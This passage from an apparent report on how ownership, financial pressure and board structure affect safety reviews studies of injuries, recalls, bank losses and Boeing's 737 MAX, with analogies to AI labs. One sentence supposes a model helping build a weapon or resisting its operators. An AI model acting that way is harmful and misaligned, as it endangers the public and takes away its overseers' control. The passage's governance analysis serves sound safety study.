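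Madsen inferred the targets from each airline's recent performance, so they may not be the goals managers had. But the peak near the target closely resembles the one Caskey and Ozel found in different data and for a different kind of accident. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to cut safety spending to meet a target. People take risks to reach goals without noticing, and a manager who is far from the goal has less reason to take them.

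### Stock options

Directors often pay chief executives in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Suppose the fixed price is $100. If the shares rise to $150, the option is worth $50. If they fall to $90, or even to $10, it is worth nothing. An executive paid this way gains when a risk raises the share price, but loses no more on the options from a large fall than from a small one.

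Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, compared chief executives' pay with product recalls. Firms that gave a larger share of the chief executive's pay in stock options were more likely to have a recall later, and had more of them. The link was weaker where the chief executive was a founder or had held the job for a long time. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a company that looks hard for defects and admits to them will have more recalls than one that keeps quiet. The link could also arise because fast-growing companies both favour options and launch more products that go wrong.

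Stock options for ordinary employees, by contrast, appear to reduce injuries. *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety* used a change in accounting rules to separate cause from effect, and found that injuries fell, apparently because employees stay longer and cooperate more. The effect was larger where workers change jobs easily, as AI researchers do. The finding probably applies only partly to AI labs, because machinists who cooperate protect themselves and each other, while an engineer with shares in an AI lab has no such personal reason to protect strangers.

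### When the owner changes

Studies of company sales test more directly whether owners affect safety, because the workplace stays the same while the owner changes, but their results conflict.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell by 11.1 to 15.0 per cent after private equity firms bought companies listed on the stock market. These firms usually borrow heavily to buy whole companies and aim to sell them a few years later, which could give them a reason to cut spending on safety. The study covered 244 such companies, bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared each workplace with others of similar size in the same industry. Injuries fell less after buyouts with more debt, as the earlier work by Cohn and Wardlaw would predict. OSHA's surprise inspections also found fewer violations after the buyouts, so the new owners had probably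 not just stopped recording injuries.

Private equity firms don't choose companies at random, and may pick ones that were about to improve. A 2018 version of the study, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, bears on this because it found that injuries did not fall when the company was already privately owned. The benefit may have come from leaving the stock market rather than from private equity itself. It was also greatest at companies followed by many analysts and whose shareholders traded often. That fits the theory of short-termism, but is in tension with Bradley and colleagues' finding that analysts make workplaces safer.

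*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised mortality by 11 per cent among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also declined. Homes owned by private equity took in healthier patients, so a simple comparison of death rates would have understated the harm. The researchers used individual patients' records to separate a home's effect on its patients from its selection of them. The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home the method could predict, and others may have fared differently. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) similarly found that complications among hospital patients increased after private equity firms bought the hospitals.

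Around 2000, American electric utilities with regulated prices sold many of their nuclear reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that the reactors did not become less safe under the new owners.

Studies of stock market listing have also produced contradictory results. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) reports fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and attributes the difference to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed companies. But *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found that American coal mines became more dangerous when a listed company bought them or their owner went public.

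Coal mines are unusually well suited to this question because federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, whoever owns it. The inspectors also rate how likely each violation is to cause an accident. Gilje and Wittry followed 4,257 mines and compared each with itself under different owners. After a publicly listed company took over a mine, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57 per cent, while more obviously dangerous violations did not clearly rise. Coal output per worker rose by about 16 per cent.

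The violations and the extra coal appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that distant shareholders cannot tell whether poor results are the manager's fault or the market's, so the manager takes risks to keep output up. They found the change only at mines near the company's headquarters, where the previous private owners had presumably lived among the miners.

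Regular inspections may explain why coal differs from the wider economy. In most industries, a company that lists its shares attracts more inspections and heavier penalties. Coal mines get regular inspections whether or not their owner is listed, so listing adds shareholder pressure but little regulatory scrutiny. This is a guess, but it would explain how both results could be right.

### Small injuries and rare disasters

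Deaths in the coal mines rose far more than violations did. Mines with a listed owner averaged 0.097 more deaths a year each, compared with a sample average of 0.022. Single-miner accidents showed the same pattern, so a few big disasters don't explain the increase. Ordinary injuries did not differ significantly between the two kinds of owner, so a researcher with only the injury logs would have seen no sign that listing was harmful.

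Deaths are so rare that the exact figure is not very reliable, and only 68 of the owners in the sample were ever listed. But injuries and disasters could plausibly change independently, because they have different causes. Most workplace injuries come from falls, overexertion and contact with objects. A large accident usually needs several failures at once, in equipment and procedures that work well enough on a normal day. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and one chance in 1,000 of an explosion, and its managers pay for better handrails but postpone the inspection of some valves. Injuries might fall to 90, a 10 per cent improvement in the safety record, while the chance of an explosion rises to three in 1,000.

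AI companies could do something similar without acting in bad faith. Wrong answers and embarrassing outputs are frequent, and customers complain about them. A lab that reduces them every year may have done nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon or from resisting its operators, and its published error rates would not show this.

Counting the disasters themselves does not solve the problem, as the earlier example of two labs with clean records showed. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Risk Indicators and Their Link* warned that even in aviation it can take years to distinguish a real decline in safety from random variation. Researchers need to compare two groups with roughly 1,650 accidents each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase in the accident rate. Madsen had 915 accidents in all, from 18 years of American aviation.

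Injury rates and disaster rates can change independently, so the modest effects found in most of these studies are only mildly reassuring. In the model of safety spending, a self-interested company was left with a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If financial pressure raised that chance by 12 per cent, as it did injuries at firms that just met their forecasts, it would be 0.22 per cent, an increase that would worry few people. If the chance rose as steeply as deaths did in the coal mines, it would be about 1 per cent. The studies do not establish which increase is the better guide to AI, though deaths are at least closer to a catastrophe than injuries are.

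### When pressure for profit does harm

Differences in who pays for an accident explain much of the conflict. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so an owner who depends on electricity sales wants the same safe, uneventful operation as the regulator. An injured worker costs a factory money. In a nursing home, by contrast, "the incentive structure is misaligned", Constantine Yannelis, one of Gupta's co-authors, said in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*. Yannelis saw little financial reason for a home to provide better care, or even to keep its patients alive.

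It also matters whether anyone can see the quality of what the owner provides. Private equity firms usually want to resell the companies they buy, and prospective buyers can read a company's injury logs. Cohn and colleagues found that the companies whose injuries had fallen most were the most likely to go public afterwards. A frail patient's family is much less able to judge whether a nursing home has enough nurses at night.

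Financial pressure did less harm to safety where someone outside management made injuries expensive enough to hold managers' attention. When the federal mine agency closed or moved an inspection office, leaving some mines much further from their inspectors, violations rose at mines with listed owners but not at privately owned ones. Caskey and Ozel likewise found that earnings forecasts had a weaker effect in states where injuries are expensive for employers, in heavily unionised industries and at firms with large government contracts, which governments often refuse to give to companies with poor safety records.

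AI companies meet some of these conditions and not others.

| What limited the harm elsewhere | AI companies in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Accidents interrupt the owner's income | Partly. An unreliable model loses customers, but harm to strangers may not interrupt sales at all |
| Buyers can judge safety | Yes for everyday reliability, hardly at all for rare dangers |
| Inspectors visit often and can impose penalties | Weak. Labs have nothing like a coal mine's compulsory visits |
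| The company has cash to spare | Mixed. Anthropic has the proceeds of its listing, and Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams have large parent businesses; OpenAI still relies on raising more |
| Managers are not chasing a target they can only just reach | Worse since 2026, when Anthropic and xAI's parent joined Alphabet and Meta on the stock market |
| The people in danger can bargain | Staff can, because they are scarce. Most of the people at risk are not staff |

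These studies support the theory that a stock market listing has mixed effects on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that the money raised should help. Caskey and Ozel's suggest that quarterly forecasts will do some harm, mainly in quarters when the company is close to meeting them. Neither pair studied a company whose founders can outvote all other shareholders.

Staff also need to feel safe enough to complain. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found in a 2021 article, summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, that employees made more safety complaints where unemployment benefits were higher, presumably because being sacked would cost them less. AI researchers can find another job quickly, which ought to make them more willing to complain, but those with large amounts of unvested shares may be more cautious than factory workers.

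Visibility may be the easiest of these conditions to change. Gilje and Wittry cite research by Christensen and colleagues on a 2010 law that required listed companies to include mine safety records in their financial reports. Regulators already published those records elsewhere, but after they appeared in documents that investors read, the mines became safer and their productivity fell.

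## Statistical studies of board membership and shared directors

A board should notice when managers neglect safety to meet a target. Boards presumably differ in how well they do this, and investors who help choose directors could make a board worse at it without ever mentioning safety. Researchers have compared boards by how independent, expert and busy their members are. They have also traced how directors carry habits from one company to another, which would matter for a lab that recruits directors from technology companies or from its own investors.

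Nearly all these studies have a selection problem. Companies choose their directors, so a reckless company may pick people who don't mind recklessness. Where selection explains a result, an outsider could still use the board's composition to predict trouble, but replacing the directors would not prevent it.

### Why companies share directors

An interlocking directorate is a tie between two companies made when one person sits on both boards. Shi (2025), in *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, calculates that 79 per cent of listed American companies had such a tie at some point between 1994 and 2023, although only 18 per cent of directors ever created one. One director can create many ties, because each pair of boards they sit on counts as one. The lawyer Vernon Jordan, who sat on nine boards for much of the 1980s and 1990s, created 36.

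Companies share directors for many reasons. A young company may want someone who knows how to raise money, and a lender may want to monitor a borrower. Directors like the pay, prestige and contacts. In the United States, the Clayton Act of 1914 bars a person from sitting on the boards of two sizeable competitors, so an AI lab's lawful board ties are mainly with its suppliers, customers and investors.

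Early sociologists treated maps of shared directors between companies as proof that a small elite ran the economy. By the 1990s, critics complained that these maps showed which companies were connected but not what effect the connections had. Mizruchi (1996), in *What Do Interlocks Do?*, reviewed these criticisms and the causes and effects of shared directors, and judged that interlocks were still a useful indicator of relations between companies. But a tie can exist for no strategic reason. If two companies relied on a shared director to coordinate their plans, they should replace one who dies or retires. Palmer (1983), in *Broken Ties*, found that companies usually did not.

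### How practices spread between boards

In one of the best-known studies of influence, Gerald Davis followed the spread of the poison pill through the Fortune 500, America's largest companies, in the 1980s. A poison pill is a defence against hostile takeovers that lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a bidder's stake grows too large. *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* (Chu and Davis, 2016) recounts that a company sharing a director with one earlier adopter was about 60 per cent quicker to adopt a pill than a company with no ties to adopters. The adoption rate was more than twice as high for companies with ties to three earlier adopters, and about two and a half times as high for those with ties to six.

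Poison pills were public, though, so a company could have copied one from the newspapers. Stock option backdating is a better test because it was secret. A company might grant its chief executive options on a day when the shares cost $50, but record the grant as made a month earlier, when they cost $40. The executive could then buy at $40, for a hidden profit of $10 a share. *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby, 2009) found that companies were more likely to begin backdating if one of their directors sat on the board of a company that already did it. The increase was about a third of the average company's chance of starting.

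Backdating also spread in ways other than through shared directors. Bizjak and colleagues found that companies tended to pick up the practice if they had the same auditor as a company that backdated or were in the same area. Dechow's *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* found that the odds of backdating were 53 to 88 per cent higher at a company whose law firm had another client that backdated, on top of the effect of shared directors. Executives may have stopped seeing the practice as wrong once their lawyers told them that others were doing it.

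In *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion*, Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2010) used data on 2,403 American companies from 1997 to 2001 to study companies that later had to correct false accounts. After adjustment for size, profitability and other differences, a company that shared a director with a manipulator had a 1.96 per cent chance of starting to manipulate its earnings in a given year, compared with 0.98 per cent for a company without such a tie. The effect was 3.6 times as large when the shared director chaired the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

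Even with the doubled risk, about 98 per cent of the companies with a tainted tie did not start manipulating that year, and 71 per cent of the companies that did start had no such tie. The number of cases was also small, at 118 in all and 89 in the main analysis.

Chiu and colleagues tested in several ways whether selection explained the link between shared directors and manipulation. If manipulating companies deliberately hired lax directors, the link should be strongest where the director shared with another manipulating company had only just joined, and it wasn't. But they acknowledge that the effect weakens once they account for companies choosing similar kinds of people.

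Shi's study deals with selection more convincingly. Many American boards make directors retire at a fixed age, often 72, so a tie between two companies may end because a shared director reached that age rather than because of the companies' plans. Shi compared how often pairs of companies made the same decisions before and after such retirements. A shared director made a company 0.27 per cent more likely to copy the other's decision to start paying dividends, and about 1 per cent more likely to copy a large dividend increase or a stock split. Companies with a shared director were also more likely to copy each other's new share issues. Shi found no clear effect on four other kinds of decision.

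Shared directors therefore do seem to influence companies. These effects are small, but they are larger than the ones Shi found by comparing similar companies with and without a tie, so selection had made that comparison understate the influence. This evidence is about dividends, however, and a secret practice such as fraud may depend more on personal contact than a public one does.

The network of shared directors has also thinned. At least 75 people sat on five large American boards in 1994, but by 2012 only one person sat on five boards of S&P 500 companies. Chu and Davis simulated the spread of the poison pill through the 2010 network. After five years, half of the companies had adopted it, compared with 62 per cent in the 1982 network. At the peak, about a quarter of adoptions came from companies tied to three or more earlier adopters, down from two-thirds. A practice that directors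 accept only after encountering it several times would now have to spread by means other than shared directors.

### Does good practice spread too?

Good conduct also seems to spread through shared directors, though less strongly than misconduct. Chiu and colleagues found that companies with more ties to honest companies were less likely to manipulate their earnings. The typical company had five ties to other boards, and their combined benefit was about three-fifths as large as the harm from one tie to a manipulator. This evidence is weak, because chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in thirteen. *Financial fraud contagion through board interlocks* (2019), which covers listed Chinese companies from 2005 to 2014, also reports that honest partners of lower status made fraud less likely.

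The decision to stop publishing quarterly earnings forecasts is a more relevant example for safety. Companies that just meet analysts' forecasts have more injuries, so a company that stops encouraging those forecasts with its own may relieve some of the pressure on its managers. Cai, Dhaliwal and colleagues, in *Board interlocks and the diffusion of disclosure policy*, found that companies were more likely to stop if they shared a director with one that had already stopped. They used the timing of these ties to separate the director's influence from the companies' choice of director.

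Safety practices could plausibly spread the same way. A director who had seen an airline run a system for reporting near misses might ask why an AI lab doesn't have one. But managers want ways to make the accounts look better, whereas a reporting system costs money and produces unwelcome news. Shi lists fourteen corporate decisions and outcomes that researchers have linked to shared directors, including tax avoidance and innovation but not accidents.

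Investor pressure can also spread through shared directors. In a proxy contest, dissatisfied investors ask the other shareholders to vote out some of a company's directors. In *Directors Career Concerns*, Zhang found that companies changed their policies when they shared a director with a target, even though they were not targets themselves. Companies whose tie to the target had ended before the contest did not react, which makes selection a less likely explanation. A proxy contest at another company could therefore affect a lab with no dissatisfied shareholders, if one of the lab's directors became anxious to keep investors happy.

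### Bank boards before the 2008 crisis

The 2007–2008 financial crisis is the closest thing to a large test of how boards handle tail risk. Banks had earned good profits for years from investments that carried a small chance of ruin, and much of the damage fell on people who owned no bank shares.

Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, compared 98 banks in 20 countries, each with assets of more than $50 billion. They scored each bank's 2006 board on features that governance advisers recommend for protecting shareholders, then measured the change in its share price from July 2007 to the end of 2008. The average bank lost 54 per cent of its value. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards lost more, both over the whole period and in the month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The result held in a larger sample of 164 banks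 in 31 countries.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, studied 98 banks. The worst-performing quarter lost 87 per cent on average in the crisis, after gaining 33 per cent in 2006. The best-performing quarter lost 17 per cent, after gaining 8 per cent. Beltratti and Stulz therefore think that shareholder-friendly boards had encouraged risks that investors liked at the time, though they allow that the conventional view of a good board may be wrong instead.

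The evidence from direct measures of risk is less clear. Stulz (2012), in *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, reports that banks with shareholder-friendly boards were closer to default in 2006, measured by how far their assets could fall in value before they no longer covered the banks' debts. But the banks that later did best in the crisis had also been closer to default by this measure. This standard measure of risk was therefore misleading, and directors who relied on it would have learned little.

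Beltratti and Stulz doubt that selection is a problem, because no bank chose its directors in anticipation of the crisis. But owners who wanted fast growth could still have chosen both a compliant board and a risky business, in which case the board did not cause the losses. A bank's balance sheet also mattered more than its governance. Banks with more capital and more deposits lost less, regardless of who was on the board.

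Erkens, Hung and Matos (2009), in *Corporate Governance in the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*, studied 296 financial companies in 30 countries. Share prices fell further at companies with more independent directors, meaning directors who don't work for the company or do significant business with it, and at companies where institutions such as pension funds owned more of the shares. Erkens and colleagues explain the two results differently. Companies with more institutional owners had taken more risk before the crisis. Companies with independent boards raised more new capital during it, which cost existing shareholders money and protected lenders.

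Suppose a bank's lenders expect to lose $5 billion, and the bank sells $10 billion of new shares to make itself safer. The lenders now expect to lose only $1 billion, so $4 billion of the new money has in effect gone to them. The new shareholders insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, so the old shareholders bear the $4 billion loss. The share price falls even though the bank is less likely to collapse.

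On that reading, the independent directors did what the public would have wanted, but they rank lower for it when judged by share price. The same mistake is possible with AI, where a board that delayed a profitable model because of a test result might look worse than its rivals on every financial measure.

Stulz and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that American banks did worse in the crisis when the chief executive owned more of the bank's stock. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held about $1.06 billion of his bank's stock, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held about $912 million. Stulz and Fahlenbrach found no sign that bonuses or stock options were to blame for the poor performance. They interpret the results to mean that these executives thought the risks were good for shareholders and for themselves. The executives resemble the sincere but mistaken director in the model of safety spending, whose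 estimate of the danger would not be corrected by owning more shares.

### Who the risk officer reports to

Most large banks employ a chief risk officer, who estimates how much the bank could lose and tells the people who can act on it. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and profits during the 2007–2008 financial crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. An officer who reports to the chief executive has to criticise the strategy of the person who sets their pay, and the board may never hear the criticism.

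Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much standing risk managers had at large American bank holding companies. Their index covered whether the risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk, meaning smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

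This is the most useful of the bank studies for AI because it measures tail risk rather than shareholders' average return. The stronger controls also came before the outcome, which supports the view that they contributed to it. But a cautious bank will probably both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans, so its existing culture may partly explain the result. A reckless bank that adopted the same formal structure might benefit much less.

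The nuclear panel's question about the senior safety manager's standing also applies to AI labs. It would help to know whether the head of safety can reach the board without going through the chief executive, and whether they earn as much as the head of product.

### Women directors and product recalls

A study of medical product recalls comes closer to physical harm than research on bank losses does. In *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, Kaitlin Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 listed American companies between 2002 and 2013. When a defect could kill or seriously injure patients, companies with women on the board announced the recall 28 days (about 35 per cent) sooner. They also announced more than twice as many recalls for minor defects, where managers have more freedom not to announce one.

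In the earlier study of chief executives' stock options, which Kaitlin Wowak also worked on, extra recalls counted as a sign of careless management, whereas here the extra minor recalls are a sign of openness. The time between discovering a defect and announcing it is a better measure, because a company has no innocent reason to want a longer delay.

Selection is harder to rule out, because companies that appoint women to their boards may already be more open to outside opinion or more exposed to public criticism. Directors also seldom decide on recalls themselves. The result comes from one closely regulated industry, but it suggests that it would be worth measuring how long AI companies take to restrict a released model after learning that it is dangerous.

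### Expertise and workload

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before 2007 and did worse in the financial crisis. Those directors may have understood the risks and approved of them. Banks that favored complicated investments may also have recruited directors who could understand them.

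Directors with financial expertise know how the company makes money, but they may not know how its product fails. Boeing's board has drawn criticism for having too little knowledge of product failure. Similarly, a director who has built a successful software company may not be able to tell whether an AI lab's test for dangerous behaviour was any good. None of these studies tests whether companies have fewer accidents when their directors have technical or safety expertise, so the case for such expertise rests on common sense and individual disasters.

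Directors who sit on many boards are also a concern. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found lower profits and share valuations at companies where most outside directors sat on at least three boards. Those companies were also less likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results. This could be because struggling companies have trouble attracting directors with time to spare. Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel (2014), in *Distracted Directors*, addressed this problem by studying the deaths of directors, because the timing of a death is unrelated to how other companies chose their boards. When a director died, colleagues who also sat on other boards suddenly had more work at the company that had lost the director, and the value of those other companies fell.

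Shi adds that busy directors carry fewer practices from one company to another. A well-known director who sits on six other boards may therefore bring less outside experience than a lab expects, as well as less attention.

### Which features predict anything

| Board feature | Support as a predictor | How far selection could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ties to companies with a bad practice | Good for accounting and finance; no evidence here on accidents | Partly, but Shi's retirements suggest some real influence |
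| Strong risk officer with access to the board | The best available, for tail risk at banks | Partly; cautious banks may create such posts |
| Shareholder-friendly board | Went with larger losses in 2008 | Perhaps largely |
| Share of independent directors | None as a protection for shareholders in 2008; may have protected lenders | Unclear |
| Women on the board | Faster recalls in one industry | Unclear |
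| Financial expertise | Went with more risk at banks | Perhaps largely |
| Technical or safety expertise | Not tested against accidents in these studies | Not applicable |
| Too many seats | Good for weaker oversight; no evidence here on accidents | Little, where deaths changed the workload |

The share of independent directors is the figure companies advertise most often, but it is among the least informative about safety culture. A director can be independent of a lab's managers and still want what its investors want, or lack the knowledge to challenge either group. Better questions are what access the head of safety has to the board and what the directors did the last time they heard bad news.

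## Boeing and BP: safety decline in two shareholder-owned companies

Statistics can show that a certain kind of board or target tends to go with trouble, but tracing one engineer's warning through a company to find out who ignored it takes internal emails, which outsiders seldom see until after a disaster. Boeing, the American aircraft maker, is unusually well documented because congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records after two of its new 737 MAX airliners crashed. A 2005 explosion at a refinery owned by the oil company BP also led to two long inquiries.

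Investigators studied Boeing and BP because both had disasters. Many other companies have impatient shareholders but no disaster, and investigators have not read their internal emails. The two cases can therefore show how financial pressure might reach engineers, but not how often it then causes harm.

### Merger, buybacks and a new rival

The popular account of Boeing's decline starts in 1997, when the company merged with McDonnell Douglas, another American aircraft maker. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle, near its main factories, to Chicago. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had changed the culture on purpose, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". (He added that it was a great engineering firm, but that people invest to make money.)

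Democratic staff wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Current and former employees told them that Boeing was an engineers' paradise when they joined and that financial managers then took it over. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The employees were also recalling these changes after the crashes, so their memories are weaker evidence than emails and test results from the time.

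Boeing's share price rose from $58 at the merger to $440 nine days before the second crash. The economist William Lazonick, whose figures the committee's staff cited, calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, and $17.4 billion on dividends. Buybacks return cash to the shareholders who sell and leave the others owning a larger percentage of the company. Lazonick argued that the payouts may have left too little money for safe design and testing.

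Boeing decided to build the 737 MAX before those buybacks. In December 2010 Airbus, its European rival, announced the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that it said would use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The next month James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably build a new aircraft instead. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

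### How one sensor could bring down an aircraft

The new engines were larger and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single bad reading could activate it.

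Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new one without training in a simulator, which costs airlines money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Anything that made MCAS look new or important put the promise at risk. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several points at which Boeing could have changed course:

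- **2012.** In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds.
- **2013.** Employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Managers also turned down an engineer's proposal for a second, computed measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost.
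- **2015.** An employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the single sensor.
- **2016.** The programme's leaders approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed knew nothing of the new version. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

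In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain did not record the remedy in the log. The next day the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 more, for a total of 346.

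### Testing the causal chain

Investors' demands may influence the board, then bonuses and budgets, and eventually lead employees to keep quiet about safety problems. At Boeing, the later steps in this process are much better documented than the earlier ones.

Boeing's pay and budget decisions favoured the schedule. After the 737 MAX's first flight in 2016, Boeing gave its chief engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the programme called the clock an "excitement generator". In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money.

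Boeing's 737 factory in Renton also provides good evidence about stop authority. Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to the general manager in June 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson, a retired naval officer, testified that when he told the manager the military would halt production over such problems, the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. But the committee's staff traced the crashes to the aircraft's design and sensors rather than to careless assembly, so Pierson's warning is more relevant to Boeing's later factory failures than to the crashes.

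Employees had reason to keep quiet. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure. In response to another question, 29 per cent said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The link to investors is weaker. The MCAS decisions show managers protecting a timetable and a promise to customers, but they don't show investors asking for cheaper software. Albaugh's first preference also fits poorly with the popular account of a management obsessed with the next quarter, because he favoured a new aircraft that cost three times as much and would not arrive until the end of the decade. The plan changed because of a phone call from a customer.

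### The board and its duty to monitor safety

Critics often blame Boeing's board for knowing too little about aircraft. The directors' careers only partly bear this out.

| Board | Backgrounds in aviation, engineering or hazardous industries | Other backgrounds included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2018, first crash | Boeing's chief executive, an engineer; former heads of a jet-engine business and an airline; the head of a power company with nuclear plants; a retired admiral and submariner | Insurance, telecommunications, biotechnology, diplomacy and trade policy |
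| January 2024, door-plug failure | Former heads of a jet-engine business and an airline; a former aircraft-parts executive; an air force general who had also flown airliners; the former head of the US Navy's nuclear reactors | Accounting, corporate finance, microchips and biotechnology |

Several members of Boeing's 2018 board should have known how to ask about danger. But according to stockholders who sued the directors after the crashes, the board had no regular way of getting safety information. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no standing instruction to report safety problems. When managers did mention such problems, they mostly discussed the cost to the business.

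This mattered because Delaware law requires directors to monitor some dangers. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 case, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for bringing serious risks to their attention, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed deaths from contaminated ice cream, the state's supreme court applied the doctrine to food safety. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream, so its board cannot leave the subject to managers. Companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so breaching this duty is one of the few ways a director can become personally liable for a disaster.

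In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the claim against Boeing's directors to go ahead but dismissed the claims against the company's executives. Zurn wrote that the board had failed to "make any good faith effort" to oversee a system for monitoring safety (Fortune, 2021). *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling in a series of cases in which Delaware judges had become more willing to hold outside directors responsible for product safety.

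Zurn ruled before any trial, at a stage when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach. In *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors pointed out that she had seen only part of the record and said they were confident that the full record would clear them. No court decided whether it would, because the parties settled that November for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, since the stockholders had sued on the company's behalf. By January 2020, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion.

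The other terms of the settlement may have mattered more. Boeing had to set up a board committee on aerospace safety, put at least three directors with relevant expertise on the board, separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, and create a safety organisation that reports to both the new committee and the chief engineer. An IAEA panel assessing safety culture would have approved of nearly all of these changes.

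### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts were missing. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) summarises the agency's final report of June 2025. The supplier Spirit AeroSystems had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets, and workers at Boeing's Renton factory had to open the panel to reach them. Nobody on the job that day had experience with these panels. The workers replaced the rivets and closed the panel without the bolts. Nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work afterwards. The investigators called the failures symptoms of "systemic nonconformance issues".

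By then the board was discussing safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers told the directors about inexperienced workers, debris left inside aircraft, Spirit's defects, repairs done out of sequence and unreliable production records, and presented plans to fix each problem. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit.

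In December 2023, a month before the panel blew off, the committee learned from one of these updates that employees had made fewer reports that year through Speak Up, Boeing's confidential system for raising concerns. The drop could mean that the factory had fewer problems or that employees had stopped bothering to report them.

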